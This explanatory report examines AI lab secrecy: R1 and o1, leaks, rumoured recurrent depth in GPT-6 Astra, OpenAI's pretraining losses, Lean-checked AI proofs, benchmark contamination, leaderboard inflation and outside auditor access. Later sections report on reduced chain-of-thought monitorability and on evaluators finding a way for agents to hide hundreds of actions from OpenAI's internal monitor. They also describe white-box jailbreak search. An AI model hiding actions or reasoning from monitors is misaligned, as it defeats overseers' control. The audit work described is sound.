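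DeepSeek showed that rewarding correct final answers can be enough to produce reasoning as good as o1's. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 needed something more elaborate, such as a reward for each step or a search through a tree of partial solutions. DeepSeek tried both and reported that neither worked well for it.

DeepSeek's work did not show that OpenAI had used the same method. Two laboratories can reach the same score by different methods, and OpenAI may have used step-by-step rewards, reasoning written by people, or some technique that DeepSeek never tried. The best evidence of overlap came from Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, who wrote on X that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1, but did not say which ideas or how many others DeepSeek had missed.

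DeepSeek might also have had some help from OpenAI's models. In a peer-reviewed version of the paper, published in Nature in September 2025, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages used to train its base model could have contained some. Those outputs might have made the base model easier to train, but they could hardly have supplied the whole method, because OpenAI was hiding o1's full reasoning.

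R1 was in one respect more useful to scientists than a leak about o1 would have been, because they could test the published method themselves. A leaked description of o1 would have been hard to check and might have left out important steps.

### Leaks and people who change jobs

Leaks can reveal far more about a particular model than any of these methods, but it is hard to know which to believe. The GPT-4 figures are among the better supported. In June 2023, before SemiAnalysis published, the programmer George Hotz said in an interview that GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion weights each, or 1.76 trillion in total. In March 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said OpenAI's best model had about 1.8 trillion. The totals agree, and Huang was in a position to know because Nvidia supplied the chips. But SemiAnalysis reported 16 experts and Hotz reported eight, so at least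 one of them was wrong about the design.

The reports about Claude 3.5 Opus were less consistent. Anthropic had promised the model for late 2024 and then removed the date from its website. In an article about disappointing results at several laboratories, Bloomberg reported that the model's schedule had slipped. According to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, SemiAnalysis answered that Anthropic had finished the model, that it performed well, and that the company was using it privately to generate training data and rewards for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using it this way made economic sense, since the previous Opus had cost customers five times as much per output token as Sonnet. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that any larger or more expensive model had been involved in training 3.5 Sonnet.

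Amodei had a stake in how people saw his company, but he was in a far better position to know than an anonymous source. The episode is a warning against accepting a leak just because it explains events neatly. SemiAnalysis's story was more detailed than Bloomberg's, and a reader could easily have mistaken the detail for evidence.

People who change jobs carry better information than most leaks, because they know what their old laboratory tried and what failed. California does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so researchers move often. Trade-secret law still forbids them to take documents or hand over protected methods. In a trade-secret case now on appeal, xAI accuses OpenAI of hiring xAI staff to get such secrets. This knowledge mostly reaches other companies. The public gets it only if the new employer publishes it or a court makes it public, as happened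 with the emails in Musk's lawsuit.

### Does GPT-6 Astra use recurrent depth?

On 1 September 2026, two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, news broke that the model used a technique called recurrent depth. Obsolete, a newsletter highly critical of AI companies, credits the story to the technology publication The Information.

In an ordinary transformer, information passes through each layer once before the model produces a token. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, reuses the same block of layers several times, which adds depth without adding weights. Olson, in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*, compares this to a factory where a small set of workstations handles each product repeatedly. A 2025 paper by Google researchers found that k layers looped L times could come close to an ordinary model with k × L layers on many reasoning tasks, according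 to an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026).

The extra reasoning happens in lists of numbers rather than words, so the model may need to write less of it down, which makes the reasoning harder for people to monitor.

According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied publicly that the company's most advanced models, including Astra, have a computation graph at most about twice as deep as GPT-4's, meaning that the longest chain of calculations behind a single token is at most about twice as long. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. If SemiAnalysis was right that GPT-4 had 120 layers, the limit for Astra is around 240 steps. A model could reach that with 240 separate layers or with 60 layers used four times. Pachocki's reply therefore rules out very long loops but doesn't establish whether Astra uses loops at all.

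OpenAI also said that its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" compared with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Recurrent depth would help explain the decrease, but so would greater capability, if Astra needs to write down fewer steps. Olson adds that OpenAI has reportedly limited the technique in Astra to keep the chain of thought useful. The article on 凤凰网 said that Astra's thinking had become completely invisible, which goes much further than OpenAI's statement.

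The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka was more careful. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) explained the technique at length six days after the release but still referred to the "architecture rumors". His caution seems right. The report is plausible, and OpenAI answered it with a limit on depth instead of a denial, but the many articles about it may all go back to a single story.

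If the report is true, the rule for estimating compute needs a correction, because it assumes that each active weight processes a token once. A model with 100 billion weights, 60 billion of them in a block that runs four times, uses as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 40 + 4 × 60 = 280 billion. Someone who knew the number of weights but not about the loops would underestimate the training compute by almost two-thirds. Measuring the model's width from its outputs wouldn't reveal the loops, since looping doesn't change the width.

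### OpenAI publishes its pretraining losses

In November 2026 OpenAI released something that outsiders could not have worked out for themselves. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of its base models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For a text of T tokens it is

L = −(1/T) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T],

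where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token that actually came next, p₂ the same for the second, and so on. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, which is why OpenAI calls this number log-perplexity.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model that scored about 0.76 was the first to produce what OpenAI calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37 percent to 40 and then to 47. Pachocki argues that such small steps have repeatedly brought abilities nobody had predicted, and OpenAI expects more such abilities to appear at scores between 0.70 and 0.68.

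Cotra and Denain (2026), researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used the record to estimate the rate of progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, they fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models by release date, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. On the fitted lines, the loss fell more in nine months of 2026 than in the three years before.

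The figure of seven depends heavily on how they drew the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written summary on a Swedish news site, reports that METR gives a range of roughly four to ten times. The slow period also partly reflects which models OpenAI chose to sell. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model released in February 2025, had a loss of 0.876, while later releases such as GPT-5.2 went back to about GPT-4's level. A line from GPT-3.5, dated to ChatGPT's launch, to GPT-4.5 falls by about 0.05 a year, which would make the pace of 2026 three times as fast instead of seven. Ending the line at GPT-4.5 favours the earlier period, but that model shows that OpenAI could already train a better base model than most of those it released in 2025.

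The measurements are also open to doubt. OpenAI made them on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it kept out of training. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the figures may not account for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer fits the same code into 3 percent fewer tokens, each token carries more information and the loss per token rises by about 3 percent, even if the model is no worse. GPT-4o's figure of 0.904 would then equal about 0.877 on the old scale, and some of the flat stretch before 2026 would come from the change of tokenizer. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve could be an artefact, though thezvi doubts it.

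Code from one company is also a narrow test. A model trained on more code, or on code written in a similar style, would predict that company's code better without improving as much at law or medicine. OpenAI acknowledges that code is a poor test for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and says it chose this set because the company relies on it most to track its own progress.

Other companies can't repeat the measurements on OpenAI's models. Microsoft came closest to an outside comparison, because it has access to the same test data and uses the same tokenizer. It reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, which it put in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that OpenAI's test can work for another company's model, but it doesn't independently check OpenAI's numbers.

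### What the losses say about the method

The record doesn't show why the loss fell faster. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI doing the research, although it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, reached a similar explanation from public information. gw points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that Brockman described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ideas and then used computing power it already had.

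This fits the dates well, but OpenAI published nothing that would test it. The record plots loss against time, not compute. If outsiders had both the loss and the compute for each model, they could work out how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods. The earlier GPT-4 report showed how loss fell with compute but withheld the amount of compute. OpenAI has now disclosed a measure of its results, but what it changed to get them is still unclear.

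Nor does the loss measure everything that makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own curve, but objected that pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. IT之家 gives the numbers. The capability scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
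|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but differ greatly in capability. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but was less capable than o1. Pachocki himself lists advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of the measure.

Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own shows a break in 2026 like the one in the loss. METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long chain of thought, so capability could have risen steadily before 2026 even though the loss barely moved. METR also found that Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026, but the change was less clear than OpenAI's, and the two companies used different test data.

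OpenAI chose the test, the models and when to publish, and it was using the record to argue for industry-wide limits based on loss. That is no reason to think the numbers are false, and publishing them had a disadvantage for OpenAI, as Pachocki acknowledges, because they show competitors where it stands. The numbers are good evidence that OpenAI's base models became much better at predicting OpenAI's code in 2026, but weaker evidence of how much faster AI as a whole was improving. Outsiders can learn almost nothing from them about the training recipe.

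### Which sources reveal the most

The table ranks sources by how much they can reveal about a closed model's methods. Those that could reveal the most are generally the hardest to verify.

| Rank | Source | What it can reveal | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaks and former staff | Almost anything, including architecture, data and failed experiments | Little without a second, independent source |
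| 2 | Rebuilding | A complete method that works | Highly as a method, but it may not be the original developer's |
| 3 | Figures the developer releases | Whatever it selects, sometimes including facts nobody else could measure | Fairly well for the stated fact, less for conclusions drawn from it |
| 4 | Compute estimates | The scale of training, but not the recipe | Within a few percent if the inputs are public, and possibly wrong by several times if they aren't |
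| 5 | Analysis of outputs and tokenizers | A model's width, some memorised documents, hints about the data mixture | Very highly for width and exact matches, less for the data mixture |

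## What does secrecy do to scientific claims about AI?

Outsiders can check a mathematical proof without knowing anything about the model that found it. But to interpret a benchmark score, they need details such as what was in the training data and how many other attempts the developer didn't report. Secrecy affects research about closed models the most, because a company can change or withdraw the model after the research is published.

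### A proof that anyone can check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, a model whose training Anthropic has barely described. Within a day, outsiders confirmed the proof was correct.

Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from basic logical rules, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The kernel has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

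The kernel can only confirm that the code proves the statement written in the code, which may not be the one mathematicians care about. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, but a different slip could turn a hard problem into an easy one, and Lean would then accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

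That could not have happened with the Riemann hypothesis, because other people had already written the statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described adding it to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, before the proof existed. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched the statement in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers accepted the result. The checkers ran on an exported copy so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

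Checking the proof didn't require trusting Anthropic or knowing how it trained Claude. The proof settles the Riemann hypothesis, but it is much weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone, because it doesn't show how many approaches failed, what the computing cost, or how much Claude depended on Alpöge's guidance. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that the published documents give no procedure that someone with an ordinary subscription could repeat. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument before mastering the mathematics around it, and that his work with AI had produced more than 250,000 pages.

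### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Six weeks earlier, on 6 October, OpenAI had posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. *New Math from OpenAI*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. OpenAI said the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. It also published shortened accounts of the model's reasoning for ten families.

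An independent panel of mathematicians, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI had consulted the panel, and it gave an estimate of the computing power. But it did not name the model or publish the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, although thezvi quotes a line telling the model to solve each problem even if it was "open".

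On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. None of the withdrawn manuscripts came with Lean code. In Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend said OpenAI should have announced the verified results first.

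About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but in about 38 of the 290 cases that Xena Project counted, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript, for example, proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main result, and Xena Project saw no reason to expect further checks to fail.

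Even a complete Lean proof may not match the paper that accompanies it. In September, OpenAI's model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a $1 million prize. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. A mathematician reading the paper may therefore be studying an argument that Lean never checked.

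Checking can also take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked the Xena Project's author to examine its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran out of memory trying to compile it, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The check was still sound, but he couldn't have done it on his own computer.

A Lean proof also doesn't show that a theorem is interesting. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, one of which had a Lean proof. Others complained about the writing, though one mathematician found that the papers he looked at cited earlier work better than he had expected from AI.

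### Failures and borrowed ideas

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, because "that is how open science works", as Infobae quotes him. These failures matter a great deal to anyone trying to judge the model, although a correct proof remains correct even if the model failed on thousands of other problems.

OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, and one family may contain several of them, so readers can't calculate a success rate by dividing 372 by 4,000. The cost is also uncertain. Suppose every one of the 4,000 attempts took three hours, including the failures. The total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each published family:

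4,000 × 3 / 372 ≈ 32.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed how long the failed attempts took, so the real figure could be higher or lower. A university deciding whether it could afford such research would need to know that figure.

Originality is even harder to check. Truthout's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the Navier-Stokes problem with Alpöge, and that the two had used OpenAI's tools, among others. After OpenAI published its solution, Buckmaster suggested that its model might have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. Lean can't settle the dispute because it checks only whether a proof is valid. An investigator would need the training data and the records of the run, which only OpenAI has.

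Outsiders could settle an earlier dispute because the evidence was public. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, replied that GPT-5 had only found existing papers he had missed. Weil's post soon disappeared.

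### Results that a few experts saw first

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced further results in mathematics, computer science and physics. It published the mathematics immediately. It also published the computer science result, a disproof of a widely used assumption about how fast algorithms can solve certain problems, and asked a group of experts to explain it. In physics, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind modern particle physics, rests on sound mathematical foundations. It gave the 1,147-page proof to five physicists and let them decide whether to release it.

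OpenAI presents this as a way to give scientists more control. The physicists include the Nobel laureate David Gross and Arthur Jaffe, a co-founder of the institute that offers the prize for the Yang-Mills problem. They are unpaid, sign no confidentiality agreements and may publish their own conclusions, according to Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Sztuczna inteligencja dokonuje odkryć. Jak ułożyć współpracę między AI a akademią?*. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* adds that OpenAI won't seek academic credit and that the groups will make sure earlier researchers are credited.

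OpenAI also had a reason to slow down. More than 8,000 people had signed a statement by mathematicians complaining that the company had rushed out the Navier-Stokes result without proper writing or citations. The physicists said they wanted to be sure the new proof was correct before releasing it.

Hindustan Times reports that critics at a Royal Society meeting three days after the announcement thought such secrecy made errors more likely and risked creating an illusion of progress. The secrecy also conflicts with AGMAI's advice to publish promptly. *OpenAI Conference at KITP*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, complains that outsiders did not know what the model had proved or how. The post also describes a physics workshop that ended three days before the announcement. All six organisers were working for OpenAI, one as an employee and five as visiting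 scientists, and the sessions on relations between physicists and AI laboratories were not recorded. The blogger presumes that the organisers knew about the Yang-Mills result and kept quiet, but offers no direct evidence.

The critics have the better argument about withholding the proof. Five distinguished physicists can improve the explanation and the citations, but thousands of readers are more likely to find a mistake in 1,147 pages. OpenAI's handling of the computer science result shows that experts can prepare an explanation while everyone else reads the original. Until the group releases the proof, other scientists can't check the claim or use the ideas in the proof.

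### Benchmark scores and test contamination

OpenAI expanded its tests on unsolved problems after its models outgrew its existing mathematics benchmarks, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Another advantage of unsolved problems is that their complete answers can't be in the training data. Benchmark answers can easily end up there, which researchers call test contamination.

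Researchers can look for contamination, where a model has trained on a test's questions, by writing new questions that closely resemble the old ones. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da, Lee and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly learned the old test. Many of the leading models showed almost no drop, so a high score from a secretive company isn't necessarily the result of contamination.

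Developers can't always remove test questions from the training data by searching for exact copies. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues trained a model with 13 billion weights on reworded test questions. The model scored about as well as GPT-4 on those tests, but standard searches for overlapping text didn't detect the reworded questions. Outsiders who can't see the training data are even less likely to find such questions.

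In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems heavily used in the industry. It had found that, for some tasks, leading models, including its own, could reproduce the original human-written fix or details of the problem. The problems came from public code, which AI developers collect for training.

Some researchers now build tests around work that nobody has published. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program* describes a July 2026 preprint in which AI agents had six days to investigate questions from two unpublished papers. The authors had kept their findings off the web, so the agents couldn't have memorised the answers. The authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Two questions are too few to measure research ability well, and the test becomes less useful once the findings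 are public.

### Reporting the best of many attempts

A developer can inflate a score without contamination by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings.

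The researchers analysed about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. A few large companies could test several variants privately and choose which score to make public. These companies also received more of the site's data, which they could use to train models that scored better on the site. The researchers estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent.

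Two identical copies of one model, submitted to test how much luck could matter, got ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them.

The effect is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1,300. If each variant gets about 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance will move its measured rating up or down by a standard deviation of about 10 points. The best measured rating will on average be

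true rating + m × standard deviation,

where m depends on the number of variants. It is 0 for one variant, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. So the developer can expect to report

1,300 + 2.00 × 10 = 1,320.

No variant has a true rating above 1,300. A competitor that submitted one equally good model would get 1,300 on average and rank lower. A 20-point lead means voters should prefer the higher-rated model only 52.9 percent of the time, but it can move a model up several places when many models have similar ratings.

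Readers could correct for this if they knew how many variants the developer had tested. Collecting new votes after release would also remove the part of the lead that came from luck, but not the part that came from a real difference between variants, which can be just as misleading. In April 2025 Meta advertised a score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, which put it second on the site. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when the site tested it.

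The site's operators disputed the paper's conclusions and said any developer could submit more models for testing. Several of the researchers weren't neutral, because they worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. But their experiment with identical copies is easy to understand, and Meta's ranking doesn't depend on their analysis.

### When a developer pays for the test

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret can prevent contamination, but then readers have to trust whoever holds them. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them, whereas no earlier model had solved more than 2 percent. Epoch AI did not disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

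OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch AI was holding back some problems for an independent check. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI admitted it should have been more open with them.

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released version of o3, which solved about 10 percent of the problems. OpenAI had tested a different model in December and had probably allowed more computation for each answer, and the set of problems had since changed, so the gap between the results doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But a reader of the December announcement couldn't have predicted how much these details would matter.

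The mathematicians chose a public proof over a private test, so anybody can run the checker again. It therefore doesn't matter who paid for the Riemann proof or how many times Claude tried. Publishing the FrontierMath questions would let outsiders repeat the scoring, but it would also let developers train on them.

### Research on models that change

A company can change a closed model without telling the researchers who study it through the API. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. They asked both whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6 percent of the time and the June version 2.4 percent. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had got much worse.

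The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. GPT-4's March version nearly always answered "prime", and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". Neither was really testing the numbers, so a model could score very high or very low depending only on its habitual guess. The study also found that a smaller share of GPT-4's code ran directly in June, largely because the newer version added formatting marks around it. When Chen's team later repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, accuracy fell from 84 percent in March to 51 percent in June. Their work shows that the model's behaviour changed a lot in three months, but it is poor evidence that GPT-4 became less capable overall.

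Companies now offer dated versions of their models that are supposed to stay the same, but they eventually withdraw them. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users about three days' notice that it would end access to Codex, its early programming model, which around 100 academic papers had used. After researchers protested, OpenAI kept it available to them through a programme for researchers. A scientist who downloads an open-weight model can run the same weights years later, even if the company stops offering it.

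More recent evidence suggests that research on closed models remains difficult to repeat. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (Angermeir, Amougou, Kreitz and colleagues, 2025) examined 86 papers from two leading software conferences in 2024 and selected the 18 that used OpenAI's models and had published materials. Only five had materials complete enough to attempt a repeat. The team couldn't fully reproduce any of the five, and only two seemed partly reproducible. Secrecy doesn't explain all of these failures, because the other 13 papers had missing files or code that no longer worked.

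Even an unchanged model may give different answers to the same question. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sent one prompt 1,000 times to an open-weight Qwen model, with the random choice of words turned off. The company got 80 different answers. Computers round numbers differently depending on how many requests they process together, and a tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it. The company rewrote the software that runs the model and got 1,000 identical answers. Outside researchers can't fix a closed model this way, because they don't control its weights or the software that runs it.

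With open weights, researchers can also check whether a company is running the model it advertises. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin used statistical tests to compare answers from paid services with answers from Meta's published Llama weights. The answers from 11 of 31 services differed from the original model's. Some providers may have compressed the weights to save money. GPT-6 Astra and Claude have no published weights, so researchers can detect that the models' answers have changed but can't easily tell why.

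### Who can do frontier research

Companies built more than 90 percent of notable new models in 2025, according to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026*. Earlier editions put their share at about 60 percent for 2023 and nearly 90 percent for 2024. Universities still produce a large share of the most cited research, but few can test their ideas at the scale of a frontier model.

According to Truthout, OpenAI spent about $15–20 million on computing to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, which carries a $1 million prize. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI did so after hearing a rumour that Anthropic had already solved one of the prize problems. Very few mathematics departments could have spent that much on one problem, even if OpenAI had let them use the model.

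AGMAI warned that laboratories using private models for mathematics could create a two-tier system and leave other mathematicians behind, according to The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'*. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* quotes the panel as saying that it did not endorse testing closed models on advanced problems. OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts a week later. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, then urged other mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

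Younger researchers have the most to lose. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* quotes Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Science, as saying that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes" before younger researchers had time to adapt. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports Buckmaster's warning that some now fear their own use of AI tools helped the companies reach results first. If that fear makes them less willing to discuss unfinished work, universities will become more secretive too.

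AGMAI's proposed ban would have a drawback too, because mathematicians would have to wait for correct answers to questions they care about. Michael Douglas, a Harvard mathematician and one of the five physicists reviewing the Yang-Mills proof, called the October release the start of "a new era". Wider access would meet part of AGMAI's objection without delaying the results.

In July 2026, OpenAI announced free access to ChatGPT for 100,000 academic researchers, part of a $250 million commitment to outside science through 2027, as R&D World reports. Free access helps a mathematician who can't afford a subscription. But the programme covers models that OpenAI has released, and the model behind the 722 manuscripts was still private when OpenAI published them, so even an academic with the best free account available could not have repeated the work.

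China is trying to build an alternative. On 11 October it launched an alliance of eight institutions that aims to bring together more than 1,000 scientists to develop AI models for mathematics. The alliance is named after the mathematician Shing-Tung Yau, who said at the launch that China was falling behind the United States in using AI for frontier science.

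## What are outside assessors allowed to see?

A few outside assessors can now see unreleased models, raw chains of thought and some training records at the leading American laboratories. But the companies choose these assessors, agree with them on what to examine, and can remove confidential evidence from their reports. Other scientists can't repeat the work, so the public has to rely on the assessors' judgement.

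### Levels of access

A customer with a subscription or an API key can measure what a released model does and look for ways around its safeguards. They can't find out what the model would do without the safeguards, or whether the company is using a stronger model internally.

Testing before release goes a little further. OpenAI has let outside groups test early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these groups looked at long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. Such tests can reveal a danger while the company can still delay the launch, but the finished model may behave differently from the checkpoint. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, faced this problem with GPT-4. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, ARC said it would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning (further training on examples it chose)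 to reliably judge the launched model's risky abilities.

Some tests need more than the ability to send prompts. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box access, in which an auditor sees only inputs and outputs, from white-box access to the weights and internal calculations. An auditor who wants to know whether any prompt can make a model give dangerous instructions has to try one prompt after another if they have only black-box access. White-box access lets the auditor calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the probability of the dangerous answer, and use this to search for a prompt that works. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing, which helps show whether it lacks a skill or only declines to use it. The company can allow all this without handing over the weights by running the auditor's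 programs on its own computers.

The weights alone don't show how training produced a behaviour, so Casper and colleagues argue that auditors also need "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results. With these records, an assessor can look up what training was rewarding when a model began to deceive people. The developer's staff can point out records that an outsider wouldn't know to ask for.

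Assessors who see code and documents can also find flaws in a company's safeguards. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to test the system that monitors its internal agents (models that carry out tasks on computers). They found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though the two groups hadn't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers had no right to disclose on their own what OpenAI had redacted.

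### Models in use before release

Companies may use a new model internally for months before releasing it. Testing shortly before release can't catch harm the model does during those months, which is one reason METR argued in January 2025 that pre-deployment testing was not an adequate way to manage AI risk.

METR's later investigation of Anthropic shows how large the gap in public knowledge can be. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR identified three recent unreleased models that had finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. METR published its findings on 5 November, more than three months after the oldest of the three had finished training. It also listed an unreleased model from 2022.

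Internal models affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put Anthropic's progress at 1.7 times its earlier rate. METR's figure was 1.9 because it included newer internal models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos.

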